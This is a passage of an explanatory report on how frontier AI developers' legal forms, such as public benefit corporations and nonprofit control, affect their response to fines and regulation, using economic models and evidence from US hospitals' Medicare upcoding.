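# How an AI developer's legal form affects its response to regulation, with evidence from hospitals

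## The legal forms of AI developers and why hospitals are a useful comparison

An organisation's legal form, such as a charity or a company with shareholders, determines who may receive its profits, who controls it and what its directors must pursue. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have tried an unusual range of forms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a company with capped investor returns in 2019, and has run its business through a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and an outside trust elects most of its board. Google and Meta build their models inside ordinary for-profit companies.

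OpenAI and Anthropic chose their structures with safety in mind. The theory, explained in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), is that a developer seeking only profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money. If that is right, legal form should also matter to governments, because fines, liability and compliance costs affect a developer mainly through its finances. An organisation that gives money less weight might comply without much of a threat, or it might ignore a threat that would make a profit-seeking firm comply.

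There is little direct evidence on how an AI developer's legal form affects its response to regulation, because few frontier developers exist and the rules that bind them are new. There is far more evidence on US hospitals, because nonprofit, for-profit and government owners have run them for decades under the same payment and quality rules, and economists have studied how each kind of owner responds.

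### Four forms, three questions

The legal forms differ in who may receive the profit, who appoints the board, and who can go to court if the organisation abandons its purpose.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it must use that surplus for its stated purpose and may not pay it out to the people who control the organization. Lawyers and economists call this ban the non-distribution constraint. It allows salaries, even high ones, if they are reasonable pay for the work. Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, so no shareholders elect the board, and sitting directors typically choose their own successors. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the purpose. In the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *Changing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could have big consequences*, Jill Horwitz, a professor of law and medicine at UCLA, says the job belongs first to the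 board, then to the regulators and the court. Members of the public generally cannot sue, and donors find it hard to do so. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued to unravel its conversion to a for-profit business and lost in May 2026. The judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had filed too late, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

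A capped-profit company is one whose investors may earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, with anything above that going to a nonprofit. The cap is set by contract and is not a separate legal category. OpenAI built its version on a limited liability company, a type of business whose founding agreement can loosen or remove managers' usual duties to investors. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The cap limited only what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's purpose could be enforced only through the nonprofit.

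Until returns reach the cap, a capped investor wants profit as much as any other investor does. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss raises further problems with caps. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or new markets for their own products, and a cap on returns doesn't weaken those motives. Other investors can take their gains through commercial contracts with the startup. Weiss adds that caps have a perverse effect, because a capped investor has less to gain from growth in the distant future and so has less reason to support giving up value now for more later. Stricter safety standards often require that sacrifice.

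A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. A PBC's shareholders may receive unlimited profit, and they elect the board unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

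Enforcement is the weak point of the PBC. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, listing on a stock exchange reduced the holding needed to sue from billions of dollars' worth of shares to $2 million. A suit must still overcome the wide discretion that the statute gives informed and disinterested directors. The charter promises to benefit humanity, but people who hold no shares cannot sue. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that little in the form would stop or even slow it.

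An ordinary for-profit company pays its profits to shareholders, who elect the board and can sue directors for breach of duty. Its charter contains no public purpose to enforce. Scholars disagree about how much this limits directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that when safety and profit conflict, the Delaware norm puts shareholders' returns first, although directors have some leeway because courts usually defer to their business judgment. Weiss thinks the leeway is large, because directors can spend on safety whenever they can plausibly link it to long-term value, courts rarely second-guess them, and a startup can ask its investors to promise in advance not to sue. If Weiss is right, turning an ordinary corporation into a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes rather little about what directors may do, and who picks the directors matters more than the company's legal form.

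### The forms in use in December 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Who may receive profit | Who appoints the board | Who can enforce a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under the control of a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Shareholders, without limit, including the Foundation | The Foundation appoints every director | Attorneys general, through the Foundation; shareholders of the PBC |
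| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Shareholders, without limit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' single share dominates the vote for the rest | Shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Shareholders; the founders' ten-vote shares carry about half the votes | Nobody |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Nobody |
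| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares | Nobody |
| Mistral AI (France) | Ordinary private company | Shareholders | Shareholders, on terms they agree among themselves | Nobody |
| Alibaba (China), maker of the Qwen models | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders | Shareholders vote; a partnership of senior managers nominates a majority | Nobody |

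None of these developers still has a profit cap. Only OpenAI had one, and its October 2025 restructuring ended it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake in OpenAI Group now owns the same type of traditional stock, which grows in proportion to the company's value. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* describes investors' potential returns as unlimited. No developer in the table is a plain nonprofit either. That leaves a comparison between five ordinary companies and two PBCs, each with an unusual controller.

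The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and can replace the company's directors at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft owned roughly 27%. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of these interests at the end of 2025 and about $41 million in grants that the Foundation made that year. No individual may keep the Foundation's gains, but its capacity to do good now rises and falls with OpenAI's share price. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the restructuring also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety and security, and OpenAI committed to moving a second director off the company's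 board within a year.

Anthropic's arrangement relies on shares that carry votes but no financial rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one special-class share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

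In early October 2026, before the listing, the Trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats but had left one empty, so it lacked a majority in practice. The remaining directors could split three against three, and the chief executive would then break the tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the company's charter by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

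xAI shows how lightly a company can shed the PBC label. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC, and it dropped that status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) warns investors that Musk will control the election of its whole board.

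### Why form might change conduct

Economists and lawyers worked out most of the reasons to expect a difference long before AI developers existed, and some of them were thinking about hospitals.

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known account of why buyers might prefer a nonprofit. Some buyers cannot tell whether they are getting what they paid for. A donor who pays for food aid abroad does not see it arrive, and a family that pays for a relative's nursing care sees only part of it. A for-profit supplier can deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. The non-distribution constraint removes this reward for cheating, so buyers have reason to trust nonprofits. Hansmann's argument does not depend on nonprofit managers being better people.

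Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a simple model in 2001. A manager has promised quality *q\** and, once the customer has agreed to a price *P*, decides what quality *q* to deliver. Delivering it costs *c(q)*, and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. Falling short also hurts the manager, through conscience or reputation, by an amount *b* for each unit of shortfall. In a for-profit firm the manager keeps every dollar saved, and so maximises

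*P − c(q) − b(q\* − q)*.

In a nonprofit the manager cannot take the money home and can enjoy it only indirectly, as pleasanter offices or a lighter workload. A dollar of surplus is then worth only a fraction *d* of a dollar, and the manager maximises

*d[P − c(q)] − b(q\* − q)*.

The for-profit manager raises quality until one more unit would cost *b*. The nonprofit manager raises it until one more unit would cost *b/d*, which is larger because *d* is less than one. If *c(q)* is *q²/2* and *d* is one half, the nonprofit delivers twice the quality, provided it promised at least that much. Customers who foresee this will pay a nonprofit more, so even an entrepreneur motivated by money may choose that form.

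In the model, shareholders in a PBC keep the full value of a dollar saved, so *d* is one, as in an ordinary company. The form can work only by attracting people with a high *b* or by handing decisions to people without shares. Anthropic's Trust is an attempt at the latter. Under a profit cap, *d* is one for investors until they reach the cap and zero afterwards.

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued that nonprofits can supply public goods that profit-driven firms provide too little of, but that their tax exemption and public trust also attract people who want these advantages without the mission. Such people can take the surplus as inflated salaries or through contracts with firms they own. Weisbrod called nonprofits run this way "for-profits in disguise". In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, this means *d* has risen back to one. The effect of the nonprofit form then depends on how well regulators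 enforce the non-distribution constraint.

Joseph Newhouse, writing about hospitals in 1970, supposed that nonprofit managers, who cannot keep the surplus themselves, care about the size of the hospital and the quality of its care, and push both as far as they can while still covering costs. They spend the surplus on more beds, better equipment and more eminent doctors, sometimes beyond what patients would choose to pay for. This theory counts against the hope that a nonprofit AI developer would be cautious. The closest match to a hospital's prestige is the capability of a developer's models, so a manager of Newhouse's type would spend spare money on bigger training runs and famous researchers. OpenAI's early history fits the theory fairly well. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recall that it hoped to live on donations, found that they fell short, and created the capped-profit company to bring in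 investors, which a nonprofit content to stay small would not have needed to do.

A public hospital can often expect the state to cover its losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, so its managers gain little by seeking extra revenue.

### Why hospitals

Hospitals meet Hansmann's condition well, since patients can rarely judge the care they receive. Similarly, customers and governments cannot easily check how carefully an AI developer tested a model.

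The United States has roughly 5,000 general hospitals open to the public. Nonprofits run nearly three in five, for-profit companies about a quarter, and state and local governments the rest. Most depend on one large payer, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Since 1983 Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed price for each inpatient stay. The price depends mainly on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category into which the hospital codes the patient, with adjustments for the local market and the type of hospital. A hospital keeps the difference if it treats a patient for less than the price and bears the loss if it spends more. All owners therefore face the same incentives, such as to discharge patients too early or avoid those who will be expensive to treat, and researchers can compare how different types of owner respond.

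The large number of hospitals also lets researchers separate the effect of a rule from other changes at the same time. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, and seven AI developers are too few for it. *Turbocharging Profits* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024), for example, compared 120 hospitals that exploited a gap in Medicare's payment rules with 1,396 that had faced similar payment cuts but had not exploited it.

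Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals behaved differently, but noted that many earlier studies had found nonprofits acting much like for-profits. *Why We Need the Independence Sector*, a study by Horwitz, used eleven years of data on all urban general hospitals in the country and found large differences in the medical services that hospitals of different legal forms offered. Horwitz did not claim that legal form caused these differences, which is sensible because hospitals do not get their forms at random. For example, a charity hospital that opened in a poor district a century ago differs from a new for-profit hospital in more than legal form.

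### Where the comparison strains

The small number of AI developers limits any conclusion. The two PBCs have different controllers, so a difference in conduct between OpenAI and Anthropic could come from their founders or products as easily as from their structures. Government-owned hospitals have no counterpart among the developers in the table.

The harms differ as well. Hospital harm is frequent enough to count and falls mostly on the hospital's own patients. The AI harms that worry safety researchers most may be rare and very large, and they would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit still delivers more quality when outsiders bear the harm, because its manager still gains little from lowering quality. But customers will not pay extra for the safety of strangers, so the entrepreneur loses the financial reason to choose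 the nonprofit form. This suggests that few developers will adopt a restrictive form, and that some of those will leave it.

Differences between owners that show up clearly in hospitals could also be fainter among AI developers because of how much capital the developers need. A nonprofit hospital can fund itself from patients' bills, donations and borrowing, without selling shares. These sources have not supplied the sums that frontier AI developers need. SpaceX put $12.7 billion into AI in 2025, according to *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. In under three months, those payments reach the roughly $3 billion in excess payments that hospitals took over about five years through the Medicare gap that Gupta and colleagues studied. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according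 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Weiss argues that whoever supplies the money or computing power gains informal influence over a board, whatever the charter provides, because even directors devoted to the public interest may yield if the alternative is to watch the company fail.

Tax exemption makes the hospital evidence harder to interpret. US nonprofit hospitals generally pay no federal income tax and can borrow through tax-exempt bonds, and in return they must show that they benefit their communities. Some behavior that seems to come from a charitable mission may instead come from wanting to keep the exemption. That incentive applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which is tax-exempt, but not to OpenAI Group or Anthropic, which are PBCs and taxed like other companies.

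Finally, AI has no agreed measure of safety. Researchers can follow a hospital's death rate for heart-attack patients before and after a rule changes, adjust it for how ill the patients were, and compare hospitals with different types of owner. For AI developers, they can record whether a company published a required report or met a deadline, but they have much less evidence about whether the model it then released was safer.

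## How a fine enters the decisions of each kind of developer

A fine deters a developer that expects to lose more by breaking a rule than it would save. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught and fined multiplied by the size of the fine. A 10% chance of a $50 million fine is an expected penalty of $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will break the rule if that saves it more than $5 million.

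The effect of a fine is less obvious when an organisation also cares about a mission. It might comply under only a small threat, or it might ignore a threat because money matters less to it. The effect depends on whether the decision-maker gives the fine the same weight as the money saved by breaking the rule. An economic model of hospitals helps explain why.

### Upcoding and the risk of punishment

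Hospitals upcode when they record patients in better-paid categories than their condition warrants. Dafny (2003), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, modelled a hospital that weighs care against profit and can upcode at the risk of punishment. In simplified notation, the hospital tries to make this sum as large as possible:

*α·f(I) + (1 − α)·[M − μ(U)·T − R(U)]*

*I* is the intensity of the care the hospital gives, and *f(I)* is the value it places on that care. The weight *α*, between zero and one, is the importance of care to the hospital, and *1 − α* is the importance of profit. The expression in the square brackets is an amount of money. *M* is Medicare's payments for all patients minus the cost of treating them. *U* is the amount of upcoding, which raises *M* by moving patients into groups with higher payments. *μ(U)* is the probability that auditors detect the upcoding,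 *T* is the penalty if they do, and *R(U)* is the cost of the upcoding itself.

The probability of detection rises with the amount of upcoding. In Dafny's example, a hospital could in theory code a bronchitis patient as a heart transplant, but the staff would have to alter or misread the medical records substantially, which would raise the risk of detection.

The hospital upcodes until a little more would bring in no more than it costs in risk and effort:

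*(1 − α)·[extra margin − extra risk × T − extra cost] = 0*

The penalty is inside the brackets with the other money terms, so the weight on profit, *1 − α*, multiplies every term and cancels out. Suppose recoding a batch of patients would bring in $100,000, take $10,000 of staff time and add one percentage point to the chance of a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty rises by $50,000, which leaves a gain of $40,000. A hospital with a weight of 0.8 on profit values this gain at $32,000 and one with a weight of 0.2 values it at $8,000, but both go ahead. If the penalty were $10 million, recoding the batch would lose $10,000 and neither hospital would do it.

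Pure upcoding leaves treatment unchanged, so the hospital gains the difference between two prices however well it treats the patient. Mission therefore doesn't indirectly change the gain from pure upcoding by leading a hospital to give more care. Dafny also assumed that the benefit of extra care does not vary with upcoding.

Dafny nevertheless expected hospitals that put more weight on profit to upcode more. This does not follow from the equation, but it could still be true for reasons the equation leaves out, and Dafny's data did show the strongest upcoding at for-profit hospitals. Pure upcoding costs Medicare money but does not harm the patient, so a hospital whose mission is only to care for patients has no reason in the model to avoid it. A hospital whose managers also dislike cheating Medicare does have a reason, which belongs outside the brackets. The penalty could also differ between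 hospitals. Dafny allowed it to be "real or perceived, monetary or otherwise", and a hospital that relies on donations may have more to fear from a public fraud case.

### A developer that can skip safety work

Unlike pure upcoding, skipping safety work can hurt people, so a developer with a mission to benefit the public has a reason to do the work even without a fine. The model below adds that reason to a simplified version of Dafny's model. It is only an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a study.

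A developer has planned some weeks of safety testing before it releases a model, and it decides how many weeks, *u*, to skip. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

*w(Bu − cu²/2 − quF) − mHu*

The symbols have these meanings, with money in millions of dollars:

- *B* is what the developer saves by skipping the first week, through lower costs or an earlier release. Here it is 10.
- *c* is how much the saving falls with each further week. Here it is 1, because the developer skips the least useful testing first and the later weeks are harder to do without.
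- *q* is how much each skipped week adds to the chance of a fine. Here it is 0.1, or ten percentage points.
- *F* is the size of the fine.
- *H* is the expected harm to other people from each skipped week. Here it is 2.
- *w* is the weight the decision-maker gives to money, and *m* is the weight given to harm to others.

The ratio *m/w* is the mission weight. A developer with a mission weight of 1 treats a dollar of harm to a stranger like a dollar of its own money. It keeps skipping work until the saving from a little more no longer covers the expected fine and the harm, which gives

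*u = (B − qF − (m/w)H) / c*,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the mission weight is 0 in an ordinary for-profit company, 1 in a PBC and 3 in a nonprofit. The weeks skipped are then:

| Fine | For-profit (mission weight 0) | PBC (mission weight 1) | Nonprofit (mission weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| $20 million | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| $40 million | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| $60 million | 4 | 2 | 0 |

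Each extra $20 million of fine reduces skipped work by two weeks for every legal form, until the nonprofit skips none. A nonprofit that gives money less weight discounts the fine and the saving from skipped work equally, so it responds to the fine in the same way. Legal form changes only how much work the developer would skip without a fine.

Mission weight and fines are substitutes in this model. The for-profit company facing a $60 million fine skips four weeks, as does the nonprofit facing no fine. With these numbers, one extra point of mission weight reduces skipping as much as an extra $20 million in fines. To stop all skipping, a regulator would need to threaten the nonprofit with $40 million, the PBC with $80 million and the for-profit company with $100 million.

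The model also shows how evidence from hospitals could be misread. A $20 million fine cuts skipped work by two weeks in both the for-profit company and the nonprofit, but that is a 20% cut for the for-profit and a 50% cut for the nonprofit. A researcher who compared percentages would conclude that the nonprofit responded more strongly. A nonprofit that already skipped nothing would show no response at all, but this would not mean it was indifferent to the rule.

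The mission weights in the table are assumptions, and the result that matters most for policy depends on them. Hardly anyone can enforce a PBC's public benefit, so the true weight in some PBCs may be close to zero. A nonprofit run as one of Weisbrod's "for-profits in disguise" would also have a low weight. If every form had the same mission weight, the three columns would be identical.

A fine might also lower a developer's mission weight. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment in which six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. If a $20 million fine lowered the nonprofit's mission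 weight from 3 to 1 in the same way, the nonprofit would skip six weeks instead of the four it skipped with no fine. A for-profit company with a mission weight of zero has no such motive to lose. The effect may be weaker for AI developers, though, because the Haifa fine was very small and a large public fine signals that a company did something wrong.

### When the fine and the saving fall to different people

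The three forms respond equally only if the decision-maker gives the fine and the saving equal weight. To relax this, let *k* be the weight on a dollar of fine relative to a dollar saved, so that the formula becomes

*u = (B − k·qF − (m/w)H) / c*.

If *k* is one half, a $20 million fine reduces skipped work by only one week, and if *k* is zero, the fine doesn't reduce it at all. Legal form can affect *k* because it helps determine who receives the savings and who pays the fine.

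In an ordinary company or a PBC, both the fine and the saving go to the shareholders. A founder who owns a tenth of the shares bears ten cents of every dollar of fine and keeps ten cents of every dollar saved, so *k* is one, as it would be for a founder who owned half. But managers' pay can lower *k*. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing models quickly gains from the saving at once, while a fine may come years later and fall on shareholders. Dafny cites a former manager at Columbia/HCA, then the largest for-profit hospital chain, who reported that the company rewarded hospital managers for moving patients into the better-paid "with complications" groups. Shareholders can raise *k* again by writing contracts that take bonuses back after a fine.

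Ambition can lower *k* in a nonprofit. An AI developer that pursued capability as Newhouse's managers pursued size and quality would skip testing to have the most capable model first, and would value that lead for more than the money it brought in. A fine would take away only money, so a nonprofit racing to build the most capable model could respond less to it than an ordinary company would, even though the nonprofit cares more about harm. A developer that believes the world is safer if it stays ahead of less careful rivals also has a reason to skip work, and a fine does not change that reason.

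#### Profit caps

Under a profit cap, the party that pays the fine changes with the developer's success. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a company that caps their returns at 100 times their stake, or $100 billion. To keep the example simple, all profit goes either to them or to the nonprofit. A $20 billion fine then has these effects:

| Profit before the fine | Investors' share, before and after | Nonprofit's share, before and after |
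|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $90 billion → $70 billion | Nothing → nothing |
| $110 billion | $100 billion → $90 billion | $10 billion → nothing |
| $130 billion | $100 billion → $100 billion | $30 billion → $10 billion |

At $130 billion, the fine costs the investors nothing and the nonprofit loses two thirds of its share. At $90 billion, the investors bear the whole fine.

The nonprofit and the investors have opposing financial incentives when the company is close to its cap. If profit is exactly $100 billion, any extra dollar the company makes by skipping safety work goes to the nonprofit, while any fine comes out of the investors' share. The nonprofit controls the company and, in purely financial terms, would collect the savings and pay none of the fine, so *k* is zero and only its mission would restrain it. The investors would gain nothing from skipping the work and would bear the fine,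 so they would have a financial reason to press for compliance.

Investors rarely know in advance whether a company will reach its cap. If they think there is a one in four chance that profit will stay above the cap even after the fine, they will expect to bear about three quarters of the fine, on average. They will discount the savings for the same reason. A cap that investors think the company is very unlikely to reach therefore has little effect on how they respond to a fine.

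Now that OpenAI's restructuring has ended its cap on investors' returns, a fine on OpenAI Group falls on its shareholders in proportion to their shares. At the stakes they held when the restructuring closed, a $1 billion fine would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $260 million, Microsoft about $270 million, and the other shareholders the remaining $470 million. The Foundation, which appoints the directors, therefore bears part of the fine and receives part of the savings.

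At Anthropic, the trustees who can elect most of the board do not personally pay a fine or keep the savings from skipped work. They still need the company to have money to train AI models, but money should matter less to them than to a shareholder. If they used their power fully, the model would predict little skipped work with or without a fine.

#### Nonprofits

A nonprofit has no shareholders to absorb a fine, so it must spend less on something, such as its staff, equipment or the people it exists to serve.

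What hospitals did with excess Medicare payments, which Gupta and colleagues studied, is indirect evidence of how a fine would affect each kind of developer. Nonprofit hospitals put most of the money into operating costs, and their death rates fell by a modest 3%. For-profit hospitals moved all of it off their balance sheets, and a large part went to executives and shareholders. If hospitals responded to losses in the opposite way to gains, a fine would hurt patients at a nonprofit and shareholders at a for-profit chain. That is a big assumption, because a hospital short of money may protect patient care and cut something else.

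The model leaves out a possible drawback of fining a nonprofit AI developer, which is that the money could come out of the safety research budget. A regulator that wanted to deter skipped testing without shrinking the safety team might prefer another sanction, such as requiring the developer to do the missing tests before release.

#### Staff who own shares

Staff at AI developers often hold shares in their employer and do much of the safety work, so their financial interests matter even when they do not sit on the board. Suppose an employee has $2 million of shares in a PBC worth $500 billion. If a fine lowers the company's value by the amount of the fine, a $1 million fine costs this employee $4, and a $1.8 billion fine costs them $7,200. If releasing a model earlier raises the company's value by 1%, the employee gains $20,000.

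Owning shares makes staff give more weight to money, which lowers their mission weight even if they care about harm as much as before. If shares doubled the weight that decision-makers at the PBC in the table give to money, its mission weight would fall from 1 to 0.5. It would then skip nine weeks instead of eight with no fine, and seven instead of six with a $20 million fine, so the fine would still reduce the number of skipped weeks by two. In this model, shareholdings make staff less careful but don't change how much they respond to fines.

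The result changes if staff can sell their shares. Regulators may take years to discover a breach and impose a fine. An employee who sells in the meantime keeps the gain from an early release and leaves the fine to the buyer, so *k* falls towards zero. Selling is easier once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has. Rules that make staff hold their shares for several years would raise *k* again. A foundation that means to keep its stake indefinitely cannot escape a later fine by selling, which gives OpenAI's structure a modest advantage.

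### The maximum fines in current law

How much legal form affects a developer's response to a fine depends on the fine's size. Three US states and the European Union have set maximum fines for developers of the most capable models.

California acted first, with the state legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Under the law, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill.

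New York took the same approach with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier version had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has adopted the same maximums and starting date, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

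The EU's AI Act allows far larger fines, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The table compares these maximums with two levels of annual revenue. The first, $500 million, is the threshold above which the penalties in California and New York apply. The second, $60 billion, is a hypothetical figure for a very large developer.

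| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $60 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.005% |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% ($1.8 billion) |

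The state fines are tiny next to what frontier developers spend. A $1 million fine equals about 35 minutes of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing capacity. In the illustrative model, a $1 million fine would lower the weeks skipped from 10, 8 and 4 to 9.9, 7.9 and 3.9. The $10 million fine that California first proposed would lower them only to 9, 7 and 3. With fines this small, nearly all the difference in conduct would come from mission weight, so if legal form affects mission weight, it matters most under laws like these.

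A developer that failed to send New York four required reports could be fined $1 million for the first failure and $3 million for each later one, or $10 million in total. New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year. That statement must name every owner of 5% or more if the company is privately held, but only owners of 50% or more if it is publicly traded. Listing on a stock exchange therefore makes it harder for the state to see who would bear a fine.

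The EU's maximum fine of $1.8 billion would have a very different effect. The expected penalty would exceed the $10 million saved if each skipped week added only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a fine. All three kinds of developer would then do all the testing, so their legal form would make no difference. But the Commission does not have to impose the maximum. To impose a fine, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

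A fine based on turnover also affects the legal forms differently once they have to pay it. A company with a profit margin of 5% would lose 60% of a year's profit to a fine of 3% of turnover. A nonprofit that spends everything it earns would have to cut spending or draw on its reserves. For a developer inside a larger group, the maximum fine depends largely on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention parent companies. If the Commission counted the whole of Alphabet as the provider, Google DeepMind's maximum fine would rise with Google's advertising sales.

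The chance of a fine may limit the EU's threat more than the size of the fine does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the new powers began. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so a small staff can create some risk for them without testing every model. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. That threat should weigh on developers of every legal form, because a developer that cannot release its model there loses both revenue and a chance to pursue its mission.

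A fine does not deter a developer from skipping work that the rules do not require. California and New York can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the developer decides much of what it promises in the framework. A developer that tests for eight weeks risks a fine if it promised ten, but not if it promised eight, however large the maximum fine. A profit-seeking developer therefore has a reason to promise little, and only concern for its mission or reputation would lead it to promise more.

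## How hospitals of each form used payment loopholes

A developer that writes its own safety framework also supplies much of the information a regulator would need to fine it. US hospitals have been in a similar position since 1983, because Medicare pays them according to diagnoses and list prices that they report themselves. Officials can check only a small part of these reports, and flaws in the payment rules have sometimes made it profitable for hospitals to change the diagnoses or prices they report. Economists have found which kinds of hospital used several of these loopholes and, in one case, what the hospitals did with the money.

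### How Medicare turns a diagnosis into a payment

Medicare sorts hospital stays into about 500 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) and gives each group a weight that reflects how much care its patients usually need. Between 1985 and 1996, the weights ranged from 0.09 for allergic reactions to 22.8 for liver transplants. The payment for a stay is the weight multiplied by the hospital's base price.

In 1988 the weight for a patient with an irregular heartbeat was 0.8535 if the patient had complications and 0.5912 if not. A hospital with a base price of $4,000 (a round number chosen for this example) would have received $3,414 for a patient coded with complications and $2,365 for one coded without.

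Administrative staff choose the code based on the patient's chart and the doctors' recorded diagnoses. Two honest clerks may disagree about whether a minor problem counts as a complication. Upcoding is therefore hard to measure, because a hospital can raise its income by inventing complications, by training its staff to search charts for real ones, or by something in between.

The average weight per admission rose from 1.13 in 1984 to 1.36 in 1996, and a 1% rise costs Medicare hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of the increase came from sicker patients. Dafny describes an earlier study in which expert coders reread a national sample of records and attributed about a third of the increase between 1986 and 1987 to upcoding, with a wide margin of error.

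### The 1988 rule change

In 1987, 190 of Medicare's 473 codes formed 95 pairs, each covering a single main diagnosis. Hospitals used the better-paid "top" code for patients who had complications or were over 69, and the "bottom" code for younger patients without complications. Government analysts then found that age was a poor guide to cost. Hospitals charged only 4% more for uncomplicated patients over 69 than for younger ones, while a complication added 30%.

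In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule, so only a recorded complication put a patient in the top code. Older patients without a recorded complication, who were relatively cheap to treat, moved to the bottom code. The patients left in the top code cost more on average, so Medicare recalculated the weights. The weights of top codes rose by an average of 11.3%, and those of bottom codes fell by an average of 6.2%. If the two heartbeat codes had changed by these averages, the payment gap between them at a $4,000 base price would have grown from about $550 to about $1,050.

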